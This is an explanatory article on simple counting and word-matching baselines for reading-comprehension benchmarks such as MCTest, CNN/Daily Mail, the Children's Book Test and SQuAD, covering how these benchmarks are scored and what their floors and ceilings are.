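# Simple heuristic and n-gram baselines for reading-comprehension benchmarks

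## How reading-comprehension tests are built and scored

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a collection of passages with questions about them and a key of correct answers. A computer system receives a passage and a question, returns an answer, and is scored on how many of its answers match the key. Researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, treat the score as a measure of how well the system understood the passages, much as schools do with students' scores.

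A program can often find the right answer without understanding the text. Sometimes it only has to count how often each name occurs, or find where the question's words appear close together. Researchers therefore run simple methods like these, called baselines, on a benchmark so that they can compare other scores with them. The best score that simple baselines reach is the benchmark's floor. *Deep Read* (Hirschman, Light and colleagues, 1999) described a program that treated each sentence of a children's news story as an unordered bag of words and returned the sentence that shared the most words with the question. With a few linguistic additions, such as a component that recognised names, it picked a right sentence almost 40% of the time, compared with 4 to 5% for random picking. The hand-made answer key listed no acceptable sentence for 11% of the questions, so even a perfect system could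 not have scored above 89%.

### Three formats

The survey *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) sorts the tests into four classes by the form of the answer. In a cloze question, the test maker removes one word or name from a sentence, and the system must restore it. A multiple-choice question comes with a short list of options, which need not occur in the passage. In span extraction, the system gets no options and answers by marking consecutive words in the passage. In free answering, the system composes its own text. Simple counting methods are of little use for free answering because they choose among answers that already exist.

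A toy item shows the difference. The passage reads: "Ann gave Ben the kite. Ben flew it. Cara watched Ben." The query is "X gave Ben a kite," and the answer is Ann. This is a cloze question with Ann, Ben and Cara as its three candidates (a candidate is any answer the rules let the system choose). Reworded as "Who gave Ben a kite?", with the three names as options, it becomes multiple choice. A span-extraction version can keep the same wording but has no options, so the system has to mark the single word "Ann" in the eleven-word passage. Eleven words contain 66 different stretches of one or more consecutive words, so the chance that a blind guess is right falls from one in three to one in 66, though the question is no harder for a person.

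### Four benchmarks

For *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) paid online crowd workers $2.50 to write a short fictional story and four questions about it, each with four options. The entry form checked every word except capitalised ones against a list of about 8,000 words that a seven-year-old is likely to know. The stories are fictional so that the answers can be found only in the text. Workers also had to mark at least two of their questions as needing more than one sentence to answer, so that word matching alone would not solve the test. In one story, a turtle called James empties the pudding shelf of a grocery store and then walks to a fast-food restaurant; the question of where he went after the grocery store takes two sentences to answer. The first set, MC160, has 160 stories, which the researchers corrected by hand. They added another check before collecting the second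 set, MC500, because if a question asks for the dog's name and only one option appears in the story, that option must be right. The form now accepted a question only if the right option was missing from the story or at least two wrong ones also appeared in it, though workers could override the check if they thought it was mistaken.

MCTest was carefully made but small. To get enough questions to train neural networks, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, generated them automatically from CNN and Daily Mail articles, which come with a few summary bullet points. Software removed one name at a time from a bullet point to make a cloze question, whose answer was the missing name. One question reads "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says." The article reports that a BBC producer will not press charges against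 a television host, and gives the producer's name, Oisin Tymon, only in the next sentence. The software also replaced all names with arbitrary markers such as "ent193", so that knowledge about famous people could not help. The CNN part alone has about 380,000 training questions and 3,198 test questions, on articles of about 760 words. No one checked the questions individually, and some contain mistakes made by the software that decides which names and pronouns refer to the same person.

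The Children's Book Test (CBT) is also a machine-made cloze test. For *The Goldilocks Principle*, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) took 108 children's books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and cut them into runs of 21 consecutive sentences. The first 20 are the context. Software removes one word from the 21st, and the system chooses between the right word and nine others drawn at random from words of the same class in the passage. Hill and colleagues kept names, common nouns, verbs and prepositions separate because they expected the wider context to matter more for some classes than for others. This held for native speakers, who restored 52% of the names when given only the sentence with the gap and 82% when also given the 20 sentences before it. For prepositions, the context raised their score only from 68% to 71%. Unlike the news questions, the CBT leaves names as they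 are, because Hill and colleagues wanted to reward background knowledge too.

To build SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 most prominent in the English Wikipedia and kept the paragraphs of at least 500 characters. Crowd workers wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the answers in it. To keep questions from simply repeating the sentences that answer them, the instructions asked workers to use their own words, and the web page disabled copying and pasting from the paragraph. The workers produced 107,785 questions. For the development and test portions, other workers answered each question at least twice more, so the key holds several versions of the right answer.

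### Accuracy, exact match and F1

Cloze and multiple-choice questions each have one right answer and are scored by accuracy, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.

Scoring spans takes more care, because two people who agree on an answer may still disagree on where it starts and ends. SQuAD therefore has two scores. One of them, exact match, is the percentage of questions on which the system's answer is identical to one of the answers in the key. The official scoring script first turns both answers into lower case and deletes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the", so "The kite." and "kite" count as the same answer.

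The other score, token F1, gives credit for partial overlap. It treats the system's answer and the key's answer as bags of tokens (here simply words) and counts the tokens they share. Precision P is the share of the system's tokens that also occur in the key's answer, recall R is the share of the key's tokens that the system's answer contains, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the answer key has "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system answers "monsoon trough". Rajpurkar and colleagues found this mismatch among their own workers. After the script removes "the", the key's answer has four tokens and the system's has two, both shared. Precision is 2/2 = 1, recall is 2/4 = 0.5, and F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. Exact match is 0. If the key has several answers, the script uses the one that gives the highest F1. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

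F1 is fairer than exact match to a nearly right answer, but it also rewards vague answers. On the toy item, a system that cannot identify who gave the kite and returns the whole first sentence gets a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/4. Its F1 is 0.4, even though it has not really answered the question. A baseline's F1 should therefore be compared with another system's F1, not with its exact-match score.

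### Chance level, floor, ceiling and headroom

The lowest useful reference point is the chance level, the expected score of picking at random among the allowed answers.

| Benchmark | Answers to choose from | Chance level | Score of human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest (MC500) | 4 options | 25% | 96.9% |
| CNN | about 26 names per article | roughly 4% | not measured |
| CBT, names | 10 candidates | 10% | 81.6% |
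| SQuAD 1.0 | stretches of the passage | 1.3% exact match, 4.3% F1 | 77.0% exact match, 86.8% F1 |

The CNN figure is rough because the number of names varies widely between articles. Short lists raise the odds of a lucky guess by more than long lists lower them, so the true chance level is somewhat above one in 26. For SQuAD, the table gives the score Rajpurkar and colleagues measured for random guessing. Small test sets also add noise. On MC160's 240 test questions, blind guessing would score anywhere from about 20% to 30%.

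The chance level depends only on the number of candidates, not on how easy they are to rule out, so a system can score well above it without understanding the text. One CBT item asks for the missing word in "She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little." The ten candidates are Baxter, Cropper, Esther and seven ordinary words such as "fingers" and "spite", which the software added because the passage had too few names. The word "Mr." rules out all seven, and Esther as well. A system that had never seen the 20 sentences of context could guess between the remaining two and be right half the time, which is five times the chance level. On the news questions, a system can beat chance without using the question. Hermann and colleagues found that the right answer was the name that occurs most often in the article for 30.5% of the CNN validation questions, about eight times chance. A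 method that always gives this name would return the same answer to every question about the same article.

So the number to beat is the floor, and only running the baselines can establish it.

The ceiling of a test is the highest score that is realistically possible, and it is rarely 100% because some questions are faulty or have no answer. For *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) checked 100 CNN questions by hand. In 8 of them, the software that prepared the data had confused who was who, and another 17 were so ambiguous or hard that the researchers did not think a person could answer them with confidence. That puts the ceiling near 75%. (Only 2 of the sound questions required combining several sentences.) The estimate is loose because a sample of 100 leaves a margin of about eight points either way, and systems get some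 bad questions right by luck, as Chen and colleagues' own neural network did with 4 of the 25. Their best combination of networks scored 77.6% on the full test set, so the ceiling may be closer to the high seventies.

Many benchmarks offer no such audit, and people then treat the human score as the ceiling, though it is better evidence of a lower limit on what is possible than of an upper one. For MCTest this is probably harmless, although Richardson and colleagues had first dropped the few raters who scored under 80%. For SQuAD it is wrong, because the human score measures how well one worker's answer agrees with those of others, and most disagreements concern a few dispensable words at the edge of the span. A system can learn where the reference answers usually begin and end. Stanford's SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard lists people at 82.3% exact match and 91.2% F1, and the best system, entered in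 July 2021, at 90.6% and 95.7%. A neural language model also outscored people on prepositions in the CBT, with 79% against 71% for people given the full context. Hill and colleagues suspect that several of the candidate prepositions often fit the gap and that people prefer the rarer one.

The distance between the floor and the ceiling is the headroom, and it can be much smaller than the raw scale. On CNN, a baseline that only measures distances between words sets the floor at about 51%, and the ceiling is 75%, so the headroom is about 24 points. The best neural network that Hermann and colleagues tested scored 63.8%, which is about 60 points above chance but only 13 above the floor.

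## Baselines that count how often a candidate appears

The simplest baselines choose an answer by counting how often each candidate appears, with little or no use of the question. They need only a few lines of code and no model training, so they are a natural first baseline to run on a cloze or multiple-choice test.

### Four counting rules

Each rule starts from the list of candidates.

1. Maximum frequency: count how often each candidate occurs in the passage and return the one with the highest count.
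2. Exclusive frequency: strike out every candidate that occurs in the question, then apply maximum frequency to the rest.
3. Corpus frequency: count how often each candidate occurs in the whole training text and return the most common one.
4. First mention: return the candidate that appears earliest in the passage.

If candidates tie, the program picks one of them at random.

In the toy passage "Ann gave Ben the kite. Ben flew it. Cara watched Ben," Ben occurs three times and the other two once each. For the question "X gave Ben a kite", maximum frequency returns Ben, which is wrong. Exclusive frequency excludes Ben because his name is already in the question. That leaves Ann and Cara tied, so the rule is right half the time. First mention returns Ann, the right answer, but only because the story opens with the giver. If it opened with "Cara watched Ben", the rule would return Cara. Corpus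 frequency returns whichever candidate is most common in the training text. If that is Cara, the rule returns Cara for every question with these candidates, whatever the passage says.

### News articles

Hermann and colleagues ran the first two rules on their news questions. Maximum frequency scored 33.2% on the CNN test set and 25.5% on the Daily Mail's, where chance is roughly 4%. Exclusive frequency scored 39.3% and 32.8%.

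Counting works here because the questions are made from bullet points that sum up the article, so they are usually about the people and places it mentions most. Excluding names already in the question helps because a short sentence seldom contains the same name twice, so those names are probably not the answer. Counting alone would often favor them, since the rest of the bullet point also tends to name the article's main figures. When Hill and colleagues applied the same exclusion to a trained neural network's candidates, its score rose from 66.8% to 68.4% on the CNN test set, but by only 0.1 points on the validation set.

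Exclusive frequency fails on the question about the BBC producer who will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson. In the extract that Hermann and colleagues print, Clarkson and the BBC each occur twice and the producer, Oisin Tymon, occurs once. The rule excludes Clarkson because the question names him, so it returns the BBC instead of Tymon.

Even when the most frequent name is wrong, the right one is usually close behind. Hermann and colleagues measured how often the answer was among the N most frequent names in the article:

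| Articles | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 30.5% | 47.7% | 58.1% | 70.6% | 85.1% |
| Daily Mail | 25.6% | 42.4% | 53.7% | 68.1% | 85.5% |

The figures for N = 1 are the scores of the maximum-frequency baseline on the validation questions. The five most frequent names in a CNN article include the right one 70.6% of the time, compared with about 19% for five names drawn at random from the 26 or so in the article. A system that always picked the right name when it was among those five would beat the best network Hermann and colleagues built, which scored 61.8% on the same questions. So most of the difficulty lies in choosing between a few frequent names rather than in searching through all 26.

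The effect does not depend on summaries. For *Who did What* (Onishi, Wang and colleagues, 2016), the researchers deleted a person's name from the first sentence of one news article and used a different article about the same events as the passage. The candidates were the people named in the passage, minus any who were still named in the question, so picking the most frequent person amounted to exclusive frequency. It scored 61%, against 32% for random picking among the two to five candidates. First mention scored 60%, probably because news reports tend to introduce their main figures at once. Choosing the last name that was most common in a large news archive scored 43%, since some people are in the news all year round. (These scores date from before Onishi and colleagues removed half the questions to bring the simple rules down to chance.)

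Picking the most frequent word can beat chance even when every word in the passage is a candidate. On a Chinese cloze test, *Dataset for the First Evaluation on Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension* (2017) reports scores of 10.7% and 8.7% for this method, compared with about 1.5% for picking a random word. The scores are six or seven times chance, but still too low for the method to be much use for answering questions.

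### Children's books

Hill and colleagues compared counting how often a candidate appears in the passage with counting how often it appears in the training text, for each of the four word classes in the Children's Book Test. The results show when each method works better. Chance accuracy is 10% for every class.

| Rule | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus frequency | 12.0% | 15.8% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
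| Maximum frequency in the passage | 33.5% | 28.1% | 28.5% | 27.5% |

For names, the useful information is in the passage. The test questions come from different books than the training text, and the hero of one book is usually absent from the others, so counts from the training text help little with a new story. On the validation set, corpus frequency recovered only 5.2% of the names, about half the chance level. The validation and test sets contain only five books each, so a few recurring characters can change this figure a lot. The pattern is weaker for common nouns, perhaps because some are common in any children's book, although a story about a boat still keeps mentioning the boat.

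For verbs and prepositions, by contrast, corpus frequency did better than passage frequency on the validation set, by 8 points for verbs and 3 for prepositions. Words such as "was", "said" and "of" are common in almost every story, and 5.5 million words of training text give a better estimate of how common they are than a passage of about 445 words.

Passage frequency scores about 30% in all four classes, probably because of how the test was made. A candidate list contains each word only once, however often it occurs in the passage, but the right answer comes from running text, where a common word has more chances to be the one removed. Suppose the ten candidates occur 6, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times, or 20 times in all. If the missing word follows the same proportions, it will be the most frequent candidate in 6 cases out of 20. Always choosing that candidate would then score 30%,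 three times chance, without using the sentence that contains the gap.

A rule's score can also be lower than the share of questions in which the right answer is the most frequent candidate. *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension* (2016) reports that this was the case in 1,071 of the 2,500 test questions on names, or 43%. Hill and colleagues' rule got 33.5% of the 2,500 right. Ties probably account for much of the difference, because a right answer that ties for first place counts towards the 43%, but a random pick among the tied names is often wrong.

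### Systems that may be counting

Counting baselines are most useful for judging more elaborate systems. Hermann and colleagues built one such system, which used a parser to work out who did what to whom in the question and in the article. It tried five ways of matching the two, and if all five failed, it used exclusive frequency. The table below shows its score and those of two neural networks.

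| Method | CNN test | Daily Mail test |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive frequency | 39.3% | 32.8% |
| Parser with exclusive frequency as fallback | 40.2% | 35.5% |
| Uniform Reader | 39.4% | 34.4% |
| Attentive Reader | 63.0% | 69.0% |

The parser-based system scored about ten times chance on CNN, but it beat its own fallback, exclusive frequency, by less than a point on the test set and did slightly worse than it on the validation set (36.3% against 36.6%). The parser clearly helped only on the Daily Mail. Hermann and colleagues attributed the weak result partly to the many relations that the parser missed.

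The Uniform Reader is a more interesting case. It is a version of the Attentive Reader, a neural network that turns each word of the article into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. The Attentive Reader then forms a weighted sum of these vectors,

r = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ,

where yᵢ is the vector of the i-th word and sᵢ is its weight. The weights, called attention, add up to 1 and depend on the question, so the network can give more weight to the relevant part of the article. It combines r with a vector for the question and predicts the answer. In the Uniform Reader, Hermann and colleagues made all the weights equal. The sum r becomes a plain average, in which a name that occurs seven times contributes seven vectors and a name that occurs once contributes one.

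This network scored 39.4% on CNN, almost the same as exclusive frequency. Hermann and colleagues took its poor result as evidence that attention matters. Without attention, the network may have learned little more than to count names and avoid those in the question, though they did not test this. The average preserves information about how often each name occurs, and the question vector can carry information about which names to avoid.

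The inference has limits. The Uniform Reader beat exclusive frequency by 1.6 points over 53,182 Daily Mail questions, a gap too large to be luck, so it must have learned something else as well. It was 2.4 points ahead on the CNN validation set. Two methods can also have the same score while getting different questions right, so one would need to compare their answers question by question to be sure.

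Some networks have counting built into their design. The Attention Sum Reader (Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues, 2016, *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network*) gives each position in the passage a weight and scores a candidate by adding up the weights wherever it occurs. If all the weights were equal, the network would choose the most frequent candidate, just as the maximum-frequency baseline does. Training makes the weights unequal, but frequent names keep an advantage. Kadlec and colleagues found that accuracy dropped significantly when the right answer was rarer than other candidates. In one of their examples, the network wrongly chose a name that occurred seven times, probably because six of those occurrences were together with the word "film". The right name occurred three times, and only once with "film".

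A preference for frequent names makes sense on CNN, where such names are more often right, but it may not carry over to other tests. On the filtered *Who did What* questions, where the most frequent person is right no more often than chance, the Attention Sum Reader scored 57%, down from 70% on CNN. Chen and colleagues' network, which does not add up attention weights across a candidate's mentions, fell from 73% to 64%. Onishi and colleagues suspect that removing the frequency cue hurt the Attention Sum Reader more. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests also differ in how the questions were made and how many candidates they have.

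Researchers can measure a system's dependence on frequency more directly by removing that feature. Chen and colleagues tested a simpler classifier that ranked the names in CNN articles by eight kinds of features. Without the frequency of each name, its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 63.7%. Without the position of the first mention, it fell to 65.9%. Removing frequency lowered accuracy more than removing any other feature except exact matches between the words around the gap and those around a name. Removing the feature for whether a name was in the question lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, but this does not show that excluding such names is useless, since the other features may have carried much of the same information.

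### Frequency and large language models

Repetition can also influence large language models. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, place or thing, and asked which version was right. The models generally preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference. Repeating a wrong answer in a reading-test passage might similarly lead a model to choose it.

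Popularity, as measured by Wikipedia page views, is a modern counterpart to corpus frequency. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept factual questions and their right answers fixed and varied the popularity of the wrong options. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 65.1% when the wrong options were chosen randomly, 58.7% when all of them were more popular than the right one, and 67.3% when all were less popular. The smaller Llama-3-8B hardly changed, scoring 44.9%, 45.5% and 44.9% in the same conditions. Abdallah and colleagues also report a strong correlation between choosing a popular option and being wrong, but this is weaker evidence than the change in accuracy, because any mistake is a popular choice when every wrong option is more popular than the right one.

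A corpus-frequency baseline also helps to show whether a model has memorised a text. For *Speak, Memory* (2023), Chang, Soni and colleagues removed the only name from short passages of 571 works of fiction and asked models to restore it without a list of candidates. Always answering "Mary", the most frequent name in the set, was right 0.6% of the time. GPT-4 restored 98% of the names in passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

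For a single book, however, 0.6% is too low a baseline. A model that recognised the book and always answered "Alice" could score well without remembering the individual passages. A fairer baseline would be to always answer with the most frequent name in each book. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) noticed that common names such as Alice were overrepresented in the earlier passages, which made the test easier. They balanced the names in their own dataset, *OWL*, and ran the test on newly published books to estimate how often a model guesses right by chance.

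## Baselines that match question words to the passage

Unlike counting baselines, which make almost no use of the question, matching baselines fill a candidate answer into the question and search the passage for the part that most resembles the result. This relies on the assumption that a true statement shares words with the text that supports it. These baselines need no grammatical analysis and no training beyond setting one or two parameters. The two best-known are the sliding window, written by Richardson and colleagues for the multiple-choice questions of MCTest, and word distance, written by Hermann and colleagues for their cloze questions about news.

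### The sliding window

The program scores each candidate in four steps.

1. Put the words of the question and the candidate into one set, S, which holds each word only once.
2. Give every word w in the passage the weight IC(w) = log(1 + 1/C(w)), where C(w) is the number of times w occurs in the passage.
3. Lay a window over the start of the passage, as many words long as S has members, and add up the weights of the words in the window that belong to S.
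4. Move the window along one word at a time and repeat. The highest total is the candidate's score.

The baseline picks the candidate with the highest score and breaks ties at random. IC stands for inverse count. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs once in the passage has a weight of 0.69, one that occurs three times has a weight of 0.29, and one that occurs 20 times has a weight of only 0.05, so common words like "the" add little to the score.

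In the toy passage, "Ann gave Ben the kite. Ben flew it. Cara watched Ben," the name Ben weighs 0.288 and every other word 0.693. For the question "X gave Ben a kite", ignoring the X, the scores are:

| Candidate | Length of S | Best window | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | Ann gave Ben the kite | 3 × 0.693 + 0.288 = 2.37 |
| Cara | 5 | gave Ben the kite Ben | 2 × 0.693 + 2 × 0.288 = 1.96 |
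| Ben | 4 | gave Ben the kite | 2 × 0.693 + 0.288 = 1.67 |

Ann correctly scores highest. But Cara outscores Ben with a window that does not contain her name. All her points come from the question's words, and she gets more than Ben because her name makes the window one word longer.

This quirk can decide real questions, such as where James the turtle went after the grocery store. The right option is "a fast food restaurant", but the passage mentions the restaurant too long after the store for one window to hold both. All four options therefore score best around the words "grocery store", where none of their own words occur. If the program treats contractions such as "he'd" as single words, the three wrong options ("his deck", "his freezer" and "his room") score 2.75 each and the right one scores 2.76. It scores higher because it has more words, which make its window long enough to reach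 back to an extra "he".

### Subtracting a distance

Richardson and colleagues knew that the window misses connections between words that are far apart, so they added a second score. The program takes the question words that occur in the passage and drops the stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "to". It does the same with the candidate's words and also drops any that are in the question. The distance score is then

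d = (average, over the question words, of the distance to the nearest candidate word) / (|P| − 1),

where |P| is the number of words in the passage and two neighbouring words are at distance 1. If either list is empty, d is 1, the highest value it can take. The final score is the window score minus d. (This is the corrected form. The 2013 paper took the smallest distance instead of the average, a mistake that the project's website, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, later pointed out.)

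In the toy passage, "gave", "Ben" and "kite" are 1, 2 and 4 words away from Ann. The average is 2.33, and dividing by 10 gives d = 0.23. For Cara the distances are 7, 2 and 4, so d = 0.43. The answer "Ben" has no words left because the name is in the question, so d = 1. The final scores are 2.13 for Ann, 1.53 for Cara and 0.67 for Ben.

The penalty of 1 has much the same effect as the exclusive-frequency rule, since it lowers the scores of candidates whose words are all in the question, but it also lowers the scores of candidates that never occur in the passage. For all other candidates, the distance score has little effect. In a story of 200 words, being 20 words further away lowers a candidate's score by 0.1, about a seventh of what one rare matching word adds, so distance mostly decides between candidates whose scores are otherwise close.

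The turtle question is one of these. The question's words are on average about 23 words from the restaurant and 39 from the room, the closest of the wrong options. The subtraction widens the restaurant's lead from about 0.01 to 0.11. The program still doesn't use the word "after", so it would give the same answer if "after" were replaced with "before".

### Word distance for cloze questions

Since a cloze question is worded as a statement, a program can also compare the order of its words with the order in the passage. The word-distance method lays the question over the passage so that the gap falls on a mention of a candidate. For each of the other question words, it counts how many places the word is away from its nearest match in the passage. It caps this offset at a maximum, m, and a word with no match costs the full m. The sum is the penalty for that mention:

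penalty = Σ min(offset of the question word from its nearest match, m).

The baseline scores a candidate with several mentions by its lowest penalty, then picks the candidate with the lowest penalty overall. The cap, m, keeps one distant word from outweighing several perfect matches. Hermann and colleagues chose m = 8 after trying values on their validation questions, and Hill and colleagues chose m = 5 for the Children's Book Test.

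The two versions also differ in where they look for matches. Hill and colleagues searched only the stretch of passage that lies under the question. Hermann and colleagues describe no such limit, and they also accepted a pronoun as a match if their software had linked it to the right person. With m = 5 and Hill and colleagues' narrower search, the toy item comes out like this:

| Gap placed on | gave | Ben | a | kite | Penalty |
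|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ben (first mention) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Cara | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

With the gap on Ann, the question lines up with "Ann gave Ben the kite" and only "a" lacks a match. With the gap on the first Ben, the question covers "Ben the kite Ben flew". The question's "Ben" is one place away from a match and "kite" is two places away, but "gave" has no match because it lies just outside the covered stretch. Searching the whole passage would find "gave" and lower Ben's penalty to 10. The word "a" adds 5 points to every candidate's penalty, so it makes no difference here. *Quasar* (2017), a question-answering dataset whose baselines include word distance, leaves stop words out of the sum.

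### Scores on multiple-choice tests

Richardson and colleagues compared their two baselines with a system for textual entailment, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text. They turned each question and option into a statement, such as "James pulled pudding off of the shelves in the grocery store", and chose the option whose statement the system rated most likely to follow from the story. The system, called BIUTEE, had done better than the median entrant in earlier entailment competitions. The scores as first published were:

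| Method | MC160 test | MC500 test |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 25% | 25% |
| Sliding window | 55.8% | 51.5% |
| Sliding window with distance | 66.3% | 56.7% |
| Textual entailment | 59.8% | 53.5% |
| Entailment and window with distance combined | 67.6% | 60.8% |

The window alone scores twice the chance level on MC500, and the window with distance beats the much more elaborate entailment system on both sets. Adding the entailment system to the baseline still raised the MC500 score by four points, which is more than luck would explain, so it must have captured something that word matching missed. Richardson and colleagues used the system off the shelf and thought that with some tuning it might overtake the baseline.

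MCTest's multi-sentence questions were meant to defeat word matching, but on the MC500 test set the window with distance got 56.1% of them right, against 57.4% of the single-sentence questions. Over all 2,000 MC500 questions the gap was larger, 55.5% against 60.4%, but still only about five points. The likely reason is that the program only has to rank the right option above three others, and words from that option often appear near the question's words even when a reader would have to combine two sentences to answer.

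The method is less accurate on school exams. Liu and Lee (2020), in *Unsupervised Multiple Choices Question Answering*, ran the sliding window without distance on RACE, a collection of four-option questions from English exams for Chinese students. It scored 35.2% on the middle-school questions and 28.1% on the high-school ones, where guessing would score about 25%. Their implementation may understate the method's accuracy somewhat, since it scored only 42.8% on the MC500 test, almost nine points less than Richardson and colleagues' original.

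A weak baseline score can still be close to that of a trained system. For C3, a Chinese multiple-choice test, *Investigating Prior Knowledge for Challenging Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) reports 43.1% for the window with distance and 49.8% for Co-Matching, a neural network. The trained network therefore scored less than seven points higher than a program that compares words. BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of other text, reached 64.5%.

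### Scores on cloze tests

Word distance did even better against its more sophisticated rival. On the news questions, Hermann and colleagues compared it with their parser-based system.

| Method | CNN test | Daily Mail test |
|---|---|---|
| Parser-based system | 40.2% | 35.5% |
| Word distance | 50.9% | 55.5% |
| Deep LSTM Reader | 57.0% | 62.2% |

The Deep LSTM Reader is a neural network that reads the question and the whole article as one long sequence of words. Trained on hundreds of thousands of questions, it scored six or seven points higher than the word distance baseline.

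Hermann and colleagues had expected the parser to beat word distance. They explain that the summary points behind the questions often reuse the article's wording, especially in the Daily Mail. One question reads "Tom Hanks is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown", and the article says that he "is good friends with Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson". Nearly all the question's words appear within a few words of each other in the article. The parser found neither the friendship nor the manager relation, so its rules had nothing to match. The clipped style of the summary points made such misses more common, and the parser's rules could not easily combine facts from several sentences.

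The frequency rules score lower on the Daily Mail than on CNN, but word distance scores almost five points higher, as one would expect if the Daily Mail's summaries copy more from the articles. Hermann and colleagues did not measure this overlap, however. They predicted that word distance would do much worse on tests that use real questions instead of cloze sentences.

Anyone who rebuilds the method from its description can also get the Hanks example wrong. If each name counts as one word, "he" is treated as Hanks and the possessive "'s" is ignored, the penalty with the gap on Carly Rae Jepson is 22, far below the 48 for a candidate with no matches nearby. But the penalty with the gap on Scooter Brown is only 4, because "friends", "with" and "manager" then line up exactly. The rule as described would therefore answer that Hanks is friends with Scooter Brown's manager, Scooter Brown. Hermann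 and colleagues report that their program got this question right, so it probably also ruled out names that were already in the question, although their description does not mention this.

On the Children's Book Test there is no summary to copy from, because the sentence with the gap simply continues the story. Hill and colleagues ran both matching methods there:

| Method | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
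|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum frequency in the passage | 33.5% | 28.1% | 28.5% | 27.5% |
| Sliding window | 16.8% | 19.6% | 18.2% | 10.1% |
| Word distance | 39.8% | 36.4% | 38.0% | 23.7% |

Word distance beats passage frequency by six to ten points for names, nouns and verbs. For verbs, it is hardly better than corpus frequency, which scored 37.3%. For prepositions, it scores below both frequency baselines. A preposition depends mostly on the words right next to it, but word distance counts a match ten places from the gap as much as a match beside it.

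The sliding window does worse than plain counting in every class, and for prepositions it is at chance. This is probably partly because its weights give a rare candidate more credit per match than a frequent one, while frequent candidates are more often right on this test. On CNN the window scored 0.6%, far below chance, which suggests that the method suits the task badly rather than that the test is hard.

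### Where matching fails

Matching methods rely on which words are present and how close together they are, so they fail when the answer depends on something else. If the toy question becomes "X never gave Ben a kite", the sliding window still picks Ann, because "never" has no match in the passage and all the old matches remain.

A question from *DREAM* (2019), a test of dialogue comprehension made from English exams, shows a subtler failure. A man says that he and his wife had planned to take the train to her parents' home, but that she persuaded him to go to the airport instead. The options for how he will travel are "by train", "by bus" and "by plane". Of the three words that differ, only "train" occurs in the dialogue. The window score for "by train" can therefore never be lower than the others, and its distance penalty is smaller, so the window with distance always chooses "by train",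 even though the couple gave up that plan.

Smith, Greco and colleagues (2015), in *A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test*, measured how often such failures occur. They combined a stronger word matcher with Richardson and colleagues' entailment scores and sorted its results on the MC500 test by type of question:

| Type of question | Number of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
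| All | 600 | 66.0% |
| Why | 62 | 80.7% |
| Order of events | 39 | 56.4% |
| Quantifiers | 37 | 53.4% |
| Numbers | 43 | 48.3% |
| Negation | 29 | 34.5% |

The system was clearly weakest on negation questions, getting about 10 of the 29 right, although Smith and colleagues had written a special rule for them. If the question negates its main verb, as in "What did James not eat for dinner?", the program reverses the word scores so that options with less overlap score higher. The rule had raised overall accuracy on the development questions by less than a point.

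Questions about numbers often require counting characters or objects in the story, and one asks for the probability of an event. The deficit on these questions is also too large to plausibly be chance. The evidence is weaker for questions about the order of events, where a gap of ten points on 39 questions could be chance. Smith and colleagues tried a rule for these questions too. For a question about what Jane did before she went home, the program looked for the sentence in which she goes home and gave less weight to everything after it. The gain was negligible, and they left the rule out. They point out that keywords can't identify every question of this type. "What did John do at home?" doesn't mention time, but it depends on the order of events if John is at the beach earlier in the story and later goes home.

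These figures come from a system with extra parts, but Sugawara, Yokono and Aizawa (2017), in *Prerequisite Skills for Reading Comprehension*, did a similar analysis of the original window with distance. They had people label 320 MCTest questions with the skills needed to answer them, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, following the order of events or using common sense.

| Skills needed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
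|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 10.3% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 8.1% |
| Accuracy of window with distance | 57.6% | 52.7% | 51.6% | 47.4% | 46.2% |

Accuracy falls slowly as questions require more skills. The baseline has none of these skills, yet it correctly answered 46% of the questions that need four of them, well above the 25% expected from guessing. There are only 26 such questions, so the true figure could easily be ten or fifteen points higher or lower. The baseline also scored 44.0% on the 134 questions that need common sense. A system that answers a question correctly may therefore not have used the skill the question is labeled with. The baseline answered only one of the five arithmetic questions correctly, but that sample is very small.

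### Word overlap in newer benchmarks

Large language models can do far more than match words, but a test that allows matching may still overstate what they understand. *NoLiMa* (2025) argues that this is a problem for many long-context benchmarks, in which a model has to find a relevant fact in a very long text. These benchmarks often repeat words from the question in the passage that holds the answer, which may guide the model to it. *NoLiMa* minimizes the word overlap between each question and its hidden fact, so the model has to connect the two by meaning.

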